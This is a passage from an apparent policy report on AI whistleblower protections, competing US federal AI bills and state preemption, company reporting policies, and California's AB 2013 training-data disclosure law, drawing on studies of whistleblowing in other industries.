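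The sponsors may have dropped the whistleblower provisions for procedural reasons. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the bill as an update of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions", and whistleblower complaints usually go to the Labor Department.

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. It had two competing proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that none would preempt stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor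 – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Protection for employees | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced May 2025 | Covers reports of federal violations, neglected dangers and security lapses | Leaves them in place |
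| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Covers reports of federal violations | Suspends laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced July 2026, since revised | None | Displaces rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Released by early December | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | Leaves stronger laws in place |
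| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | None mentioned in the sponsors' November announcement | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 2026 | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The newest bills could make employee protection more useful even if they do not provide it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so a worried engineer could talk to an official on site. Without a rule against retaliation, that engineer might be protected only by state law. Grassley's bill would help because it would protect employees who report to regulatory officials.

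### Should states give up their laws in return?

Sponsors of preemption want one national standard. Obernolte and his cosponsors presented the July FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic also circulated a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company confirmed the draft and called its policies "sensible". *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put the company's business interests first.

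Bullock would accept federal requirements for audits, safety publications and incident reports if they replaced only the equivalent state rules. The Commerce Department can write detailed regulations and has far more resources than any state. But Bullock considered the June draft harmful overall because its preemption went well beyond the state laws it would replace. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, welcomed the July bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

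Parshall noticed another risk in the July bill, which did not tie its preemption of state laws to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the duty to publish on free-speech grounds, the state laws could remain preempted with nothing to replace them.

Whistleblower groups have mostly argued for federal protection without discussing what might be given in exchange for it. In a June 2025 letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they pointed out that past whistleblowers had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports Grassley's bill, also objected to the preemption in the July FRONTIER Act.

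The argument against a patchwork of state laws is reasonable for duties to publish, since writing a different training-data summary for every state would impose costs on developers. It is weak for retaliation, because a company can comply with fifty whistleblower laws at once by not punishing people who make reports. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* also recounts how Congress has passed whistleblower laws for one industry after another, including nuclear energy in 1978. Sarbanes-Oxley has operated alongside state whistleblower laws since 2002.

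If Congress did insist on an exchange, its value to employees would depend on which federal text passed. Replacing SB 53's employee provisions with Grassley's bill would help far more people than it hurt, because contractors and staff outside SB 53's covered group would be protected in California for the first time when they report dangers. Covered employees would still lose SB 53's anonymous reporting channel and the chance of an injunction.

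## What makes employees report, and do legal protections work?

Most whistleblowers who have been studied reported for moral reasons, and most suffered for it. Studies of other industries suggest that more employees report when they expect a reward, or when losing their job would cost them less. There is less evidence that anti-retaliation laws protect the employees who use them, because few have won their claims. Very little of this research covers AI companies.

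### Thirty famous cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. They picked the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on most cases, relying mainly on interviews and news reports.

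At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, though many also had other motives, and at least a third held a grudge. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases where the facts were unclear). At least 20% lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats. Only 13% sought anonymity. Half first reported to someone outside the organization, and over 80% made their last report to an outsider.

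These figures cannot show what causes people to report, because the lists include only people who came forward and were heard. Researchers would need to compare them with colleagues who knew the same facts and kept quiet. If most of those colleagues also had moral objections, such objections would not explain who reported. At least 43% of the people in the sample feared retaliation and reported anyway, but the sample leaves out everyone whom fear kept from reporting.

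The fame of these cases probably distorts the other figures too. A dismissal makes a case more newsworthy, so the sample may overstate how often employers retaliate. It almost certainly understates how often insiders report anonymously, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

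The finding about motives has some support elsewhere. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 people who had exposed fraud by drug companies. Although the law could pay them 15% to 25% of the money recovered, they said their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. But this study, too, included only people who had come forward, and people tend to describe their own motives favorably. Half of those interviewed also reported stress-related health problems.

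### What AI employees know about reporting

AIWI has surveyed employees of frontier AI companies. It sent a separate link for each company through its own network, later invited responses publicly, and collected no names. Koch described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. All respondents doubted that the government would understand and act on their concerns, and about half doubted their own ability to judge whether a risk was serious. About 55% were unaware of a reporting policy that their company claimed to have, and over 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers.

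Koch didn't say how many people responded when he presented these results, so "unanimous" could mean fifteen people or several hundred. Recruiting through a whistleblower group also probably overrepresented worried employees. The survey can help identify obstacles, but it can't show how common they are.

AIWI developed a newer survey with Coventry University that is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Questions about details that only insiders should know help screen out impostors. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies.

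In interviews described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), engineers readily identified unfair automated decisions and inaccurate outputs, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act. A law against retaliation does not give them any of these, although it may make complaining less dangerous.

Employees who don't know the law can also miss out on its protection. Koch described a Google researcher who lost their job after alleging research misconduct. The researcher happened to have used the word "fraud" in emails to the company, which helped bring the complaint under whistleblower law. With different wording, the researcher might have had no case. The researcher also found a suitable lawyer through a friend, and Google eventually settled.

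### Evidence from other industries

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where many could claim a share of the money the government recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

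Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain from suing companies for defrauding the government. Where the expected reward rose, people filed more lawsuits, and a larger share of them settled. If the money had mainly attracted false claims, that share should have fallen.

Employees also seem more likely to report when losing their job would cost them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator after their states raised unemployment benefits. This is some of the best evidence that fear of dismissal keeps employees from reporting. But unemployment benefits arrive within weeks, while a retaliation claim may take years and fail.

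Most claims failed in the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Moberly examined more than 700 decisions in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won 3.6% of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided, and 6.5% of those that went on to the department's judges. Many lost because they had missed the deadline or the law did not cover their employer, so nobody had to decide why the employer had punished them.

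The law may have helped employees despite the low success rate. Those with strong cases may have settled, and some employers may have avoided retaliation for fear of a claim. Congress has since doubled the deadline to 180 days and clarified that the law covers subsidiaries. But Moberly's findings are a warning for AI legislation, because a generous contributing-factor test doesn't help an employee who is not a "covered employee" under SB 53, or who misses the 90-day deadline in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

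Employees who report inside the company also risk retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers first reported internally, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented involved people who had done so. The second figure sounds worse than it is, because most people start with their employer and a company can hardly punish someone for a report it does not know about. Still, the figures give an employee with a serious concern good reason to see a lawyer before telling a manager.

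Internal channels can still work. Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed more than a million hotline reports from American public companies. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. But it suggests that a large number of reports is not a sign of a bad company.

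Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The figures closely match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which counted tips from anyone, including customers and suppliers. Only about half of those tips came from employees.

### When is a share of the fine worth nothing?

SEC awards are 10% to 30% of the penalty, so the award for a tip that leads to a $10 million penalty is between $1 million and $3 million. The largest award, in 2023, was nearly $279 million. But most people who send tips get nothing. Beri and Baker note that the agency received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people.

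Beri and Baker recommend a similar reward scheme for AI, with a percentage above the SEC's unless the fines are very large, because AI employees may be giving up lucrative careers and companies could gain a great deal from breaking the rules. The reward must stay below the fine, or an employee and a company could arrange a violation and split the profit. Money played a part in only 27% of the cases they studied, but just four of the 30 whistleblowers had used a legal process that could have paid them.

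Some critics worry that paying whistleblowers weakens their moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker say experiments have produced conflicting results on this question, but they think the benefits of rewards outweigh the risk. They also advise governments to introduce rewards gradually, since companies might cite a very generous program as a reason to resist audits.

A more basic problem is that a percentage reward depends on a fine. In the case of the San Francisco engineer with the pathogen result, the company has broken no law, so the state cannot fine it, and the engineer would receive no reward even if the percentage were higher than 30%.

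Even for a violation of SB 53, an SEC-style reward would be modest at best. A single fine cannot exceed $1 million, and the SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed that amount. Without that threshold, an engineer would get at most $300,000, or about six months' pay for a typical Anthropic engineer. The EU can fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but neither the AI Act nor the EU Whistleblower Directive provides for rewards.

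AI employees can still earn SEC awards if they report that a company misled investors, for instance about its safety test results. For dangers that break no law, a fixed payment for useful information or a fund that replaces lost income would make more sense than a percentage of penalties. Evidence on unemployment benefits suggests that income support might encourage reports, and it would give employees less reason to exaggerate than a large prize would.

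### A dedicated office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive and investigate tips about the whole AI industry. It would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform and use cybersecurity measures to protect whistleblowers' identities. It could also help enforce laws other than safety laws, for example by collecting tips about people smuggling AI chips to China. Foreign whistleblowers might receive S visas, which the United States gives to people who help investigators, and those facing threats of violence could enter witness protection.

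The office could also advise employees who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report. This would address the self-doubt that AIWI found in its survey. Respondents also strongly supported a single reporting channel. AIWI already offers something similar through its Third Opinion service, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information or where they work. A government office could do more if the law protected anyone who relied on its advice. Without that protection, a court could later decide that an employee who followed the advice did not have reasonable cause.

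Beri and Baker want the office to be well staffed, noting that critics consider the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people far too small for its tens of thousands of tips. But Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide could notice the gravest dangers from AI, and that the most critical cases may number in the dozens. An AI office might therefore need fewer people to sort tips, but they would have to understand the technology well enough to recognize an alarming test result.

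Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI reports to have this expertise, meet deadlines for replying, and publish anonymous figures on outcomes. They also say that an agency with the power to act is as important as protection for whistleblowers. If the office could investigate only violations of law, it could tell the engineer with the pathogen result that the concern was serious, but it couldn't act on it.

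### What companies promise their own staff

For now, most employees of AI companies who have a concern will probably raise it with their employer first. SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, but companies differ in how much they reveal about their reporting policies.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed public example. It covers employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it protects good-faith reports, defining good faith as a reasonable belief. For reports of misconduct, OpenAI aims to reply within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days.

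Under OpenAI's policy, AI safety concerns go through a separate process that is not a formal investigation. The compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can also refer the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. Handling these concerns without a formal investigation makes some sense, because many safety disputes are about judgment rather than misconduct. But an employee who thinks a launch is dangerous may learn only that the right executives have considered the matter.

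The policy allows staff to report to government authorities without telling OpenAI first. It also lists unauthorized disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. Outside evaluators are not on its list of authorities, so it offers little help in a dispute like the one over the October 2026 firings.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revised policy at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy still had no appeals process and did not commit OpenAI to publishing figures on reports. Its promises may be unenforceable, because most American employment is at will. AIWI had sent OpenAI its recommendations before the revision, though OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy.

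Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously to the officer responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns that officer. The company promises internal and external reviews of whether it follows the reporting policy, which AIWI considers a first among frontier AI companies.

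The other companies have published less. In answers collected in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and said it had further internal policies. xAI said its policy was not public and covered only violations of law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, relied on the companies' own descriptions, which can overstate their protections. Asked about reports to outsiders, such as journalists, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they fully protected them. OpenAI added that its policy specifically protected reports to government agencies.

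The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) rated AI companies' reporting policies out of 10, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the commitments companies make to whistleblowers in their safety frameworks.

| Company | What it has made public | Reporting policy (Future of Life Institute) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
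|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | 4.8 | 25% |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 4.7 | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 10% or less |
| Meta | Only parts of its policy, according to AIWI | 2.2 | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | Framework describes anonymous channels and protection from retaliation | Not rated | 75% |
| xAI | Framework promises protection; policy not public | 1.0 | 75% |

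xAI's scores show how much depends on the document. Its safety framework promises to protect whistleblowers, but the company told the Future of Life Institute that its reporting policy did not explicitly prohibit any specific form of retaliation. Neither score measures how a company treats people who report. Figures on reports, outcomes and retaliation complaints would be much better evidence.

AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblower policies, because the policies contain no trade secrets. One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

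### False reports, leaked secrets and lost trust

Stronger protection will probably bring some fraudulent reports as well as truthful ones. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment in which participants played employees, managers and prosecutors. When protection was easy to obtain, participants made more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones, so prosecutors learned less from each report.

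This is a good argument for requiring reasonable belief and hiring competent investigators, but a weaker one against protection itself, because a false report does most of its damage when an authority believes it. Beri and Baker similarly argue that rewards weaken a company's incentive to obey the law only if false tips succeed so often that the company expects fines whether or not it complies. Motive is also a poor guide to accuracy, since at least a third of the whistleblowers in their sample held grudges and the wrongdoing they reported was real.

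The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But most of these laws, like SB 53, do not protect employees who publish what they know. An engineer can also report that a model helped novices make a pathogen without attaching the instructions it gave them.

A government office that stored the most alarming test results from every AI company would be an obvious target for spies and would need strong security. But refusing to protect whistleblowers does not keep the information inside the company. The sixteen anonymous cases that AIWI counted all went through journalists, who have no duty to protect a company's trade secrets.

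The effect on trust inside teams is harder to measure. Safety researchers need to discuss half-formed worries freely, and they may hold back if they think a colleague could report a casual remark to the attorney general. However, AIWI, which has an interest in making this case, argues that good reporting systems make employees more satisfied and loyal. People may also speak more freely when they know their employer cannot punish them for it.

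Companies could respond to the risk of reports by telling fewer employees about sensitive work. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch, recalled a former OpenAI employee saying that he often could not tell the person next to him what he was working on. AI companies have commercial reasons for this secrecy, so whistleblower law is unlikely to be the main cause. But even with strong legal protection, employees cannot report test results they never see.

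## Why require disclosure of training data, and how much detail does each reason need?

Training-data disclosure laws require a company to publish information whether or not an employee speaks up. Supporters want them for at least six reasons: to enforce copyright, protect personal data, judge a model's quality and bias, check its test scores, protect the workers who prepare the data, and inform buyers. A general description of the data helps considerably with some of these aims, but is of little use to an artist who wants to know whether a particular work was included.

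### Who wants disclosure, and why

Artists and publishers who want to enforce copyright cannot demand payment for copying they don't know about. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), an official analysis of California's training-data bill, quotes the Concept Art Association calling developers' methods of acquiring data "unscrupulous, opaque and predatory". But Shen and colleagues point out that disclosure would not protect creators if training on their work is fair use, meaning a use that US law allows without permission.

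How the developer obtained its copies can matter as much as what it copied. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion.

Privacy and labor groups want people to know whether developers have used their personal information. The California Labor Federation made this argument for AB 2013, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 2013* (2024). The Federation was also worried about bias in systems that help decide whom to hire.

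Training data is a weaker guide to a model's bias than this argument suggests. Shen and colleagues note that a model trained on balanced data can still be biased, and that a developer can offset unbalanced data by giving extra weight to underrepresented groups during training. An employer could learn more about a hiring tool by testing it on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or race. A description of the data would still help the employer decide which groups to test.

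Researchers want to know what is in the training data so they can judge whether test scores reflect a model's ability. If the data included a standard test's questions and answers, the model can score well by reproducing them. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers raised this problem in the appeal over AB 2013 and argued that undisclosed data can also hide illegal material.

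Shen and colleagues add another reason for disclosure, which is to protect the data workers who label examples and write new ones. They cite reporting that Kenyan workers did traumatizing labeling work without job security. A possible model is a 2010 California law that requires large retailers and manufacturers to publish what they do about slavery and trafficking in their supply chains.

The Assembly committee's main reason for AB 2013 was to inform buyers. The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, said consumers could use the information to compare products or make up for a product's shortcomings. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California in the appeal, compares the summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that people also need the information as citizens, because AI systems increasingly affect what they read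 and see online.

A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that knowing a model's training data doesn't help much in predicting how well it will do a particular job. This is a fair point about performance, which buyers can test themselves, but testing won't show a hospital whether the developer had licenses for its data or used patients' records without consent. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* argues that companies using AI hiring tools, which already face lawsuits, can't assess their legal risk without some disclosure.

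### Five levels of detail

Shen and colleagues divide disclosure into two kinds of description and three kinds of access:

- **Dataset description:** what the data contains, such as its size, its sources, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned it.
- **Acquisition description:** when, how and from whom the developer got the data, including licenses, consent, and the pay of data workers.
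- **Membership access:** a yes or no answer to whether a particular work or record was in the training data.
- **Sample access:** part of the data, or the instructions that the developer used to generate synthetic data.
- **Full access:** all the data that the developer used to train and test the model before release.

They then identify the least detail that each of the six reasons requires. Most of the reasons involve a general question that a description can answer and a more specific one that needs more than a description.

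| Reason | What a description can show | What requires access to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Whether the developer bought or licensed its data | Whether a particular work was in the data (membership access) |
| Personal data | Whether the data includes personal information | Whether it includes a particular person's information (membership access) |
| Quality and bias | How the developer gathered and cleaned the data | Whether the data represents the people the model will serve (sample or full access) |
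| Test scores | Whether the developer removed test questions | Whether a particular question was in the data (membership access) |
| Data workers | Who did the work, where, and for what pay | Nothing more |
| Informing buyers | Which products avoid personal data or underpaid labor | Nothing more |

All of this assumes that the developer tells the truth, which outsiders can rarely verify.

Data workers need developers to disclose only how they acquired the data. A paragraph on pay and working conditions would reveal very little about the data itself, but Shen and colleagues found no generative AI legislation that required one.

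Membership access also has problems. Suppose a developer trained a model on the records of an addiction clinic. If anyone could ask whether a particular person's record was in the data, a yes would reveal that the person had been a patient, so the developer would have to check that people were asking only about themselves. Researchers with a secret set of test questions would have to show the developer those questions to ask whether the data included them.

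Some problems become known only when outsiders can search the whole dataset. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public image dataset that developers commonly used for training. A developer could have honestly described its use of LAION-5B without mentioning this material, because the developer might not have known it was there.

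### An illustrator looks for her drawing

Suppose an illustrator posted a drawing of a fox on her public website in March 2023. She wants to know whether an image model was trained on it, and the developer is willing to answer truthfully.

An artist looking for her drawing in a model's training data can learn from a dataset description that the model was trained on about a billion images, mostly from public web pages, and that many were under copyright. Her drawing could be among them, but so could almost any picture online.

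She learns from an acquisition description that the developer's crawler collected images from 2022 to 2024, and that the developer licensed others from a stock-photo agency. Her drawing was online during that period. If the description includes the crawler's name, she can look for it in her website's visitor records. Finding it there would be good evidence that the developer copied the drawing, although the developer might have filtered the drawing out before training. She could also rule out her own website as the source of any drawing she first posted in 2025.

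With membership access, she submits the drawing and learns whether the search found it in the training data. A yes settles the question, but a no is less conclusive because a search for exact copies would miss a cropped or recolored version posted by someone else. Shen and colleagues describe the same weakness in text searches, which can miss paraphrases and translations.

The illustrator would probably learn nothing about her fox drawing from sample access. If the developer released 10,000 images chosen at random from the billion in the dataset, and her drawing was in the data once, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in the sample. Membership access, which would give her a yes or no about that drawing, would be much more useful to her, although a researcher studying the dataset as a whole would learn far more from the sample.

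Full access would let her, or an expert working for her, search for altered copies and count them. But the developer would have to reveal a billion images to answer a question about one drawing, including private photographs and pictures it may have promised the stock-photo agency not to share. Membership access would answer most of her question and reveal almost nothing else.

Confirmation that the drawing was in the training data would give the illustrator a much stronger basis for demanding payment or going to court, but it would not remove the drawing from the model. The Assembly committee noted in 2024 that developers could remove a piece of data only by retraining the model from scratch. Researchers have since developed methods meant to remove the influence of specific data, but Shen and colleagues say that these do not guarantee a change in what the model produces.

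### The specification gap

Shen and colleagues call the difference between what a disclosure law is meant to achieve and what it requires developers to publish a "specification gap". In January 2026 they found no policy that required membership access, although lawmakers had cited copyright and privacy as reasons for disclosure.

AB 2013 shows how such a gap can develop. In April 2024 the bill required a description of each dataset, including its source or owner. The Assembly committee proposed replacing this with a "high-level summary" of the datasets together, because it feared that competitors could combine the details and work out exactly what data a developer had used. Later amendments let developers give the size of their data in general ranges. The final law requires developers to disclose, among other items, whether the data includes any copyrighted material. For a large image model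 the answer is almost certainly yes, so the illustrator would learn nothing from it.

The Labor Federation lost more when the Senate amended the bill. The version it supported covered systems that make predictions and decisions, including hiring decisions. The amendments limited the bill to generative AI, which excludes conventional programs that only score job applicants.

Shen and colleagues' criticism is persuasive on copyright and individuals' personal data, where even a more detailed summary would not answer people's questions. It is less persuasive on informing buyers, since a good description could tell them most of what they want to know. AB 2013 had supporters with very different aims, and no single document could have satisfied them all. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, warned the Assembly committee that the right format depended on the intended reader. Engineers could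 use technical detail that would be useless to most of the public.

Shen and colleagues suggest that laws could close the gap by requiring more disclosure, or researchers could do so by developing methods that let outsiders check how a developer used data without seeing much of it. They also advise legislators to choose a clear purpose for each disclosure, because disclosure does not suit some goals. For copyright, this might mean keeping the public summary short and giving rights holders a separate way to ask about their works, as some proposals for identifying individual works would.

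### Does a general summary show people where to look?

Defenders of summaries can reply that a summary may be useful even if it doesn't answer the illustrator's question. Popular AI makes a version of this argument, noting that a summary may give an illustrator a dataset's source and collection period to check.

The argument works if the summary names a dataset that outsiders can search, because the illustrator can then look for the fox herself and learn roughly what membership access would show her. It fails if the summary names only broad categories. OpenAI's California summary lists "publicly available data" as a source and, according to Popular AI, dates the start of data collection to around 2018. That description fits almost everything posted online since then, so the illustrator can't use it to find out whether her fox drawing was included.

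A summary could also help a rights holder build a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court let authors suing OpenAI inspect its training data, giving them far more access than any disclosure law would have. But suing a large developer over one drawing would cost the illustrator much more than she could expect to win, unless she joined with others. A lawsuit is more realistic for a publisher or a stock-photo agency.

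Journalists, academics and nonprofits may benefit more from summaries than individuals do, because they can compare many summaries and investigate anything unusual. For example, a reporter who noticed that one developer had licensed hospital records could ask the hospital whether its patients had agreed. Shen and colleagues want disclosure laws to be designed with these readers in mind.

Disclosure doesn't help if developers list every kind of data whether or not they used it. After the United States began requiring food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because overreporting was less risky for companies. A developer can similarly write that its data may include copyrighted works and personal information, whatever the data contains, and if every developer does this, the disclosures won't help anyone choose between products. Google's California summary already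 says "may include" for copyrighted material.

### Why not leave disclosure to the companies?

Before these laws took effect, developers chose how much to publish, and the largest ones published little about their data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a finding that many companies did not document their training data even internally, for fear of discovering personal information or copyrighted material. A legal duty to publish could be valuable simply because companies would have to find out what is in their data before describing it.

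Public pressure increased disclosure for a while. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked companies to submit reports on their practices, and the companies it scored published new information on an average of about 17 of its 100 questions. Even so, their average score on training data was only 34%, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

The 2025 averages, 31% for data acquisition and 15% for data properties, are based on different questions, but companies did become less cooperative. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

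The 2025 scores also varied widely. On data acquisition, Wan and colleagues gave AI21 Labs 92%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero. But AI21 Labs scored zero on the properties of its data, so a company can disclose where its data came from without disclosing what is in it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, although developers are best placed to measure this.

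The type of customer seems to explain some of the difference. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on questions about the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. This is a small sample, and IBM's perfect score raises the average, but the pattern makes sense because a bank can refuse to buy a model until the developer answers its questions. This weakens the case for compulsory disclosure to large business buyers, who can often get what they need by contract. Illustrators and data workers lack that bargaining power because the developer is not trying to sell them anything.

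## What does California require developers to publish about training data?

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data that covers at least twelve items. The largest developers have responded with short, general statements. OpenAI describes the data behind all its systems in fewer than 300 words, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names any dataset. The state can probably seek penalties for an inadequate summary, but the statute does not define an adequate one. A developer that names its sources also risks copyright claims far larger than the likely penalty.

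### Who must publish, and when

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines a developer as a person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, and fine-tuning can count. A ten-person company that fine-tunes an open model on medical leaflets and sells the result to patients would be a developer, but a shop that uses ChatGPT to write its advertisements would not, because it has not changed the model.

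The companies that have responded show how widely the law applies. QuillBot's *AI Models and Training Data* addresses the statute's disclosure requirements for a writing tool, and Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) does so for a much smaller developer than OpenAI. Inflection discloses that some of its data is "synthetic distilled data", which suggests that it trained partly on another model's outputs.

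It is unclear how much a company must publish about a model it only fine-tuned. The duty covers data "used by the developer", which in the example would be the leaflets. But the summary must describe the datasets used in the system's "development", which could include all of the original model's training data. The company may not know what that data was. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge in xAI's lawsuit acknowledged a similar question about systems that incorporate other companies' technology but did not have to answer it.

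The duty applies to systems released since January 1, 2022, that are available to Californians, whether or not they pay. It does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A hospital's medical staff also do not count as members of the public, so a hospital can build a model for its own doctors without publishing anything. The statute counts testing and validation as training, so developers must also describe the data they used to test or validate a model.

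There are three exemptions:

- systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, such as detecting intrusions;
- systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace;
- systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity.

A general model that can also find security flaws would not be exempt, because that is not its only purpose. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that there is no exemption for trade secrets. SB 53, by contrast, lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish.

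Developers must post documentation before each new release or substantial modification. Even companies that release models every few weeks can do this easily if they post a general statement, because such a statement seldom needs revision. OpenAI's statement does not name any model, so the company could post the same text before every release, and readers could not tell how the training data changed from one version of ChatGPT to the next.

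### The twelve items

Six items call for a description, a number or a date:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
- the number of data points, for which the developer may give general ranges, or estimates if a dataset keeps changing;
- the types of data points, meaning the kinds of labels or, for unlabeled data, its general characteristics;
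- the period in which the developer or others collected the data, and whether collection continues;
- the dates when the developer first used the datasets.

For the other six, the developer must state whether:

- the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
- it bought or licensed the datasets;
- they include personal information;
- they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of people without identifying anyone;
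- it cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose;
- it used synthetic data.

AB 2013's disclosure item on personal information covers less than the term suggests, because it uses the definition in California's consumer privacy law, which excludes much of what people or the media have lawfully made public. A developer could argue that a name and photograph from a public web page do not count. It might then truthfully report that its datasets contained no personal information, even if they contained millions of names.

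### How general can a summary be?

Sokhansanj (2026) reports in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the attorney general had issued no guidance on AB 2013 by January 2026. In *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, Crowell & Moring asks whether a phrase like "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough to comply.

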